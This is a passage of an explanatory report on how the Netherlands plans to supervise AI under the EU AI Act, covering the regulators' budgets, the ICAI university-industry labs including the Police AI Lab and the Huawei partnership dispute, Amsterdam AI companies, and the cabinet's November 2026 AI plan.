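| AP | The Hague | Prohibited practices, transparency rules and most high-risk uses, such as recruitment, education, benefits and law enforcement |
| RDI (digital infrastructure) | Groningen | Central contact point, critical infrastructure and some products |
| ILT (environment and transport) | The Hague | Critical infrastructure and some products |
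| IGJ (health), NVWA (food and consumer products) and the Labour Authority | Utrecht and The Hague | AI in products they already supervise |
| AFM (financial markets) and DNB (central bank) | Amsterdam | AI in the financial sector |
| Procurator General at the Supreme Court and a division president of the Council of State | The Hague | AI in the administration of justice |

The AP and the RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, would jointly coordinate the other supervisors. The minister of economic affairs is formally the contact point for Brussels, but ICTRecht explains that the RDI would do the work on the minister's behalf. The two bodies also plan a "sandbox" in which organisations can test AI systems and get advice.

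The government chose to divide supervision among existing authorities because AI is used in nearly every sector. An inspector of medical devices already knows how a faulty device harms patients and would have to learn only about AI, whereas a new central authority would have to learn about hospitals, banks, toys and schools. Companies would also keep dealing mostly with supervisors they know.

The drawback is that the authorities' supervision can overlap. A bank that uses AI to screen job applicants and to assess loans could face the AP for the first system and a financial supervisor for the second, and the two might interpret the same rule differently. The draft bill therefore requires the authorities to sign agreements on sharing information and interpreting key terms. The AFM, which would gain tasks under the bill, called it workable in June but wanted changes to the division of work,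 capacity and data sharing, according to Drimble's *Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening uitvoerbaar, maar aanpassingen nodig voor effectief toezicht* (2026).

The bill would let supervisors take an AI system off the market, investigate under a false identity, and impose the AI Act's full fines, which go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. It adds no duties for companies beyond those in the AI Act.

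### What the AP can enforce in December 2026

Nothing indicates that the bill had become law by early December 2026. It was in public consultation that spring, and both houses of parliament still had to vote on it. The EU's deadline for naming supervisors had passed in August 2025.

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, so companies must follow it whether or not the Netherlands has a supervisor ready. The bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. On 2 August 2026 new transparency rules took effect and the European Commission began enforcement, as Monterie (2026) reports in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*. But the Commission's direct role is mainly to oversee the makers of general-purpose models. If a Dutch web shop hides from customers that they are talking to a chatbot, the AP cannot yet fine it under the AI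 Act.

The delay matters less for high-risk systems because the EU has postponed the rules for them as well. Most duties for uses such as recruitment will start on 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Netherlands therefore has about a year to prepare to supervise the systems that worried the AP in February.

Older laws fill part of the gap. Recruiters and debt collectors process personal data, so the AP can already investigate them under the GDPR, which also restricts important decisions made entirely by computer. Applicants who suspect discrimination can turn to the courts or the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Under current law, the AP could deal with another case like the tax authority's use of nationality, but it is less certain that it has the staff to find one early.

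### Money and the new chair

The AP has a budget of €59.9 million for 2026. This falls to €56.8 million in 2027 and €49.4 million in 2030, while the AP says it needs €100 million, according to Monterie's *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (2026). The cut for 2027 is €3.8 million smaller than the government had planned a year earlier, but the budget for 2030 is still about 18% below the 2026 budget before inflation.

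Regulators seldom underestimate their own needs, so €100 million may not be the right figure. But the AP's workload is clearly growing. It received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, up 75% in a year, according to Gore-Langton's *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026). It already struggles to handle complaints on time, and the AI Act would add three large areas of supervision.

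Three members of parliament proposed a motion on funding for AI supervision on 17 November 2026, eleven days after the Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set out its wider plans for AI. The text, in the Tweede Kamer's *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s* (2026), points out that the AI Act obliges member states to give supervisors enough resources, and that the government has not yet reserved any money for this from 2028. It asks the government to work out what supervision requires and report back before the spring budget of 2027, though the funding itself would need a separate decision.

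Geert Potjewijd became chair of the AP on 1 August 2026 for a five-year term. Potjewijd spent 27 years at the Amsterdam law firm De Brauw and defended companies such as Meta, TikTok, Uber and Booking.com. Bits of Freedom and other critics think this record damages the credibility a privacy regulator's chair needs. Supporters answer that Potjewijd knows privacy law from practising it, unlike the previous chair, Aleid Wolfsen, a former mayor of Utrecht who came to the AP with little background in the field.

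Potjewijd may not take part in discussions about several former big tech clients until May 2027, according to Drimble's *Voorzitter Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens moet afzijdig blijven over ex-klanten* (2026). This would change little for Meta, since the Irish regulator leads on most privacy cases against it. It would matter more for Uber and Booking.com, which have their European headquarters in Amsterdam and so fall under the AP. The restriction does not cover cases about municipalities, benefit agencies or the tax authority, where the Dutch algorithm scandals have happened. The day before Potjewijd's term began, Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom's *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026) offered congratulations and asked for more enforcement, partly because of the government's experimental profiling of citizens.

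## University AI labs and AI companies

The AI Lab for Public Services, a university lab in Utrecht, studies how government bodies can use AI reliably and explain the results. The Dutch tax authority, whose risk model played a part in the childcare benefits scandal, is a partner. The lab began in 2022 and in February 2026 joined the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a national network of about 60 AI labs (ICAI, 2026).

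### How an ICAI lab works

For each lab, a university and an outside partner agree on a research agenda for about five years and fund at least five doctoral researchers. The partner may be a company, a hospital, a public body or a charity, and some labs have several partners or universities. Doctoral contracts last four years, but the lab runs for five because, according to ICAI, the students never all start on the same day.

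The university gets money, data and practical problems to work on, while the partner learns the results early and gets a chance to recruit the researchers. In Amsterdam, the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize worked with computer scientists on product recommendations and the flow of goods. According to the University of Amsterdam, the map-maker TomTom wanted detailed maps for self-driving cars, and the Netherlands Cancer Institute wants better treatment.

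Researchers in the Utrecht lab often stay employed by a ministry or agency and divide their week between it and the university. This makes it easier to put findings to use, but it is probably hard to write a critical thesis about one's own employer.

Amsterdam's two universities founded ICAI in April 2018, and the first six labs were all in Amsterdam, Delft and Utrecht. By April 2026 the network had launched 60 labs with 160 partners, attracted more than €300 million and created places for 670 doctoral researchers, according to ICAI (2026). These totals, which include labs that have since closed, average about €5 million and 11 doctoral researchers per lab. Two of the oldest labs, with the chip company Qualcomm and the engineering company Bosch, went on to a second term.

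The largest expansion was ROBUST, a programme that started in 2023 with 17 labs and 85 doctoral researchers. The Dutch Research Council paid €25 million of its €87 million in funding, and companies, universities and other partners contributed the rest. The network, founded in Amsterdam, is now a formal collaboration of 18 research institutions, according to CWI's *Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence strengthens partnerships*.

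### Where the labs are

ICAI's list of labs has 76 entries but covers fewer labs, because a lab with sites in two cities usually appears twice. Only 39 entries name a city. Another 16 can be matched to a city using the University of Amsterdam's overview, ICAI's announcement about the Utrecht lab and the names of institutes in Nijmegen and Eindhoven.

| City | Entries that name the city | Placed by other means | Total |
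|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Delft | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Utrecht | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Leiden | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rotterdam | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Randstad** | **22** | **10** | **32** |
| Nijmegen | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Eindhoven | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Den Bosch | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Enschede | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Maastricht, Tilburg and Wageningen | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Elsewhere** | **17** | **6** | **23** |

The Randstad has 32 of the 55 entries with a known location, or 58%. Counting only entries that name a city, its share is 56%. Another 21 entries have no known location, so the Randstad's share of all entries could be anywhere from 42%, if none of them are there, to 70%, if all of them are. Amsterdam's lead over Delft is also less certain than it looks, because Amsterdam's university publishes an overview that makes its labs easier to locate.

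The Randstad also accounts for about half of the Dutch economy, so a share of 58% is roughly in line with its size. Nijmegen has more labs than Utrecht, mostly in medicine, and ICAI says it deliberately spreads its labs across the country. However, the count gives large and small labs equal weight and includes finished labs.

### The Police AI Lab

In 2017, three doctoral researchers from the University of Amsterdam began working inside the police to help detectives analyse large amounts of seized data, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Politie gaat samenwerking met UvA aan voor analyseren in beslag genomen data* (2017). The Police AI Lab, the sixth on ICAI's timeline, also includes Utrecht University and Delft University of Technology. The University of Amsterdam left in September 2024, though ICAI still lists the Amsterdam site.

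The Amsterdam group looked for patterns in photos, text and video. The larger Utrecht group, with five postdoctoral and seven doctoral researchers, studies how a computer can reason with legal arguments and explain its conclusions. Another project is about the legal safeguards the police need before they can use AI to produce court evidence. Researchers also spend part of their time with police innovation teams in Driebergen and Amsterdam, according to ICAI's *Police AI Lab*.

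One line of research has led to a tool for online trade fraud. The police receive more than 40,000 reports of it a year, according to slides by the lab's director, Bex (2023). Some don't describe fraud. For example, the seller may have sent the wrong product, or the buyer may never have paid. The researchers wanted a program that could advise people whether to file a report.

*Argumentation-driven information extraction for online crime reports* (Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues, 2019) divides the analysis of a crime report into two parts. Machine learning picks out facts from the person's own account, such as a payment or a missing parcel. A formal reasoning system then combines these facts into arguments for or against fraud. If an important fact is missing, the program can ask for it.

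Suppose someone writes that a phone never arrived but does not mention payment. The program asks whether the buyer paid. If not, it can immediately advise against filing a report. Asking whether the seller used a false name is useful only if the buyer did pay.

The lab's researchers call a conclusion "stable" once no further answer could change it, at which point the program can stop asking questions. Testing for stability by trying every combination of the missing answers quickly becomes impractical, because 20 yes-or-no questions already have more than a million combinations. *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (2022), a paper in Utrecht University's *Publicaties Nationaal Politielab AI*, therefore uses an approximation.

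This approach makes the advice fairly easy to explain because the legal steps are explicit. Rotterdam's welfare model had no such steps. But the method suits trade fraud because the law on it is compact and few facts are relevant. Writing rules for whether a family is likely to break the conditions of its benefits would be much harder.

One of the lab's researchers, who also works for the police as an AI scientist, has been putting the system into use, according to Utrecht University's *Data-driven police work*. The result appears to be the "Smart Choice Tool" that the police now have in their online reporting forms. The tool works in Dutch, which can be a problem for people who struggle with the language, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. The police had the research organisation TNO test whether people could understand the tool, and followed its advice on wording and design. The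 most serious error would be to discourage a real victim from filing a report, since the police might then never hear of the case.

Other work from the lab is relevant to human oversight of AI. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found in *'Just like I thought'* that front-line officials trust an AI recommendation if it confirms their own professional judgement. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a human check to make AI safe, because officials who accept only advice that matches their own judgement will catch some of the computer's mistakes but learn little from it when their own judgement is wrong.

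Utrecht University's *Two new PhD candidates start at AI Labs* describes a newer doctoral project on whether the way the police collect data puts bias into their AI models. The police are paying for such research themselves before a scandal occurs, unlike Rotterdam.

### Huawei and the influence of partners

Partners that help write a research agenda can influence research without changing its results. The best-known Dutch dispute over this involves the DREAMS Lab, which Amsterdam's two universities set up with the Chinese technology company Huawei. Under a four-year deal signed in May 2020, Huawei paid €3.5 million for nine researchers to work on search engines, according to Times Higher Education. The lab is not on ICAI's list, but it had a similar design, and one of its three founding professors, Maarten de Rijke, is ICAI's scientific director.

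Several leading universities abroad had already cut ties with Huawei over national security. The University of Amsterdam's Central Works Council accepted that the deal was legally sound but thought it made the company look respectable despite its role in human rights violations in China. The council wanted an ethics committee to give a public opinion before the university signed such agreements.

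Frank van Harmelen, one of the founding professors, defended the terms in Ad Valvas' *A derailing social discussion is a risk factor*. The researchers could publish everything, worked for the universities and kept all data on university servers. Huawei had a month before each publication to apply for patents, a condition he called normal for companies such as Philips.

Two members of parliament asked the government why it had allowed the deal. The education minister answered that Dutch universities decide for themselves whom to work with, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Wiersma en Weverling* (2020). Officials and the intelligence service had discussed the risks with both universities but had no power to approve or reject the agreement.

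The universities' safeguards deal well enough with secrecy and access to data, but they don't settle who chooses the research questions. By Van Harmelen's own account, the draft plan contained categories of text for a search engine to detect and possibly filter out. The researchers accepted "violent intent" but had "cultural conflicts" removed as too political, particularly in a Chinese context. They were evidently free to refuse, but it is still uncomfortable that the category reached the draft, and a researcher who needed the money more might have accepted it.

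*The Washington Post* later reported that Huawei had tested software for recognising Uighurs, an oppressed Muslim minority in China. According to Ad Valvas' *Should one always refuse to partner up with controversial companies?*, the board of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam condemned ethnic profiling but kept the partnership, arguing that search technology for European languages could not be used for such profiling. Van Harmelen added that universities also work with Shell and ING despite those companies' legal troubles, and hoped that the lab could have a small positive influence on Huawei.

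The board's argument about language is not very convincing. Methods for filtering text in one language often work in another, and multilingual search was one of the lab's aims. Open publication doesn't help either, because it lets everyone, including the Chinese government, use the results.

The universities have since become stricter. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam returned Chinese funding for non-AI research after doubts about its independence, and called even the appearance of dependence unacceptable, according to Erasmus Magazine's *VU Amsterdam returns controversial research funds to China*. The University of Amsterdam widened its vetting of partners after student protests in 2024. Its joint projects must not contribute to human rights violations, undesirable military uses or serious environmental damage, according to AURDIP's *University of Amsterdam*.

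Such rules would flag another case like Huawei's, but they do little to limit ordinary commercial influence. A lab that studies how a web shop should recommend products will pass any human rights test, even if its doctoral researchers spend four years on a question that matters mainly to web shops. Research council money only partly offsets this influence, since in ROBUST it covered less than a third of the programme.

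### AI companies and where their computers stand

Many of the companies in the Amsterdam labs sell something other than AI. Booking.com, for instance, funds research in Amsterdam and Delft on machine learning for travel recommendations. Its head office is in Amsterdam, though its parent company is American.

Nebius, which rents out large numbers of AI chips, has its head office in Amsterdam. It emerged in 2024 from the break-up of the Russian internet group Yandex. Its first large data centre is in Mäntsälä, Finland. A company like this can run its business from Amsterdam without a large connection to the city's congested electricity grid, so the limits on new data centres need not drive it away. For the same reason, its presence in Amsterdam is not evidence that much AI computing happens there.

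Weaviate, another Amsterdam company, makes a database for AI applications. It stores each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. This lets a chatbot find a passage about "dismissal" when the user asks about "getting fired". The software is open source, and customers can run it on their own machines or in the cloud, so the computing need not take place in Amsterdam.

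The most important Dutch company for AI, ASML, is outside the Randstad, in Veldhoven near Eindhoven. It builds the machines that chipmakers use to print the finest circuits, and the makers of advanced AI chips depend on them. No AI company in Amsterdam has a comparable position in the world market. The cabinet calls ASML a "unique asset in the global AI stack", according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026).

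SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, runs the national supercomputer, Snellius, for researchers in Amsterdam. But the government has chosen Groningen, in the north, for its planned "AI factory", a facility where companies, researchers and public bodies will be able to use powerful computers. SURF is also one of the developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, with TNO and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. According to NL Digital Government, 27 municipalities joined the model's first trial in February 2026, for a virtual assistant called Gem that answers residents' questions.

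### The cabinet's plans of November 2026

State secretary Willemijn Aerdts presented the cabinet's AI vision on 6 November 2026. Its five priority sectors are healthcare, energy, food, security and high tech. For companies, the cabinet plans a digital marketplace for tested AI applications and more joint purchasing by public bodies. It also expects two new institutions, one for disruptive innovation and one for investment, to help AI companies raise money.

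The only sum of money in the cabinet's 28-page AI plan is €120 million for Dutch participation in a European AI project, according to *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The cabinet had already set aside this money in September. It wrote that infrastructure, talent and research need more lasting investment, but did not say how much. Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, called the plan "a toothless tiger".

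That criticism seems fair about money. Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Aerdts moet ambities NDS bijstellen* that Aerdts had already scaled back the national digital strategy in September for lack of extra funds. Doctoral researchers at ICAI's labs need four years of secure funding, so a statement that talent matters is of little use to the labs without a budget.

The decisions that matter most for the Randstad are still to come. In the first quarter of 2027 the cabinet intends to estimate how much computing power the country needs, present its plan for Groningen and set out its approach to data centres. It is also considering an AI safety institute modelled on the British one, with advice due in December 2026. In mid-November NPO Radio 1's *We zitten aan het Amerikaanse AI-infuus* described the current cabinet as close to collapse, so a different one may have to take these decisions.
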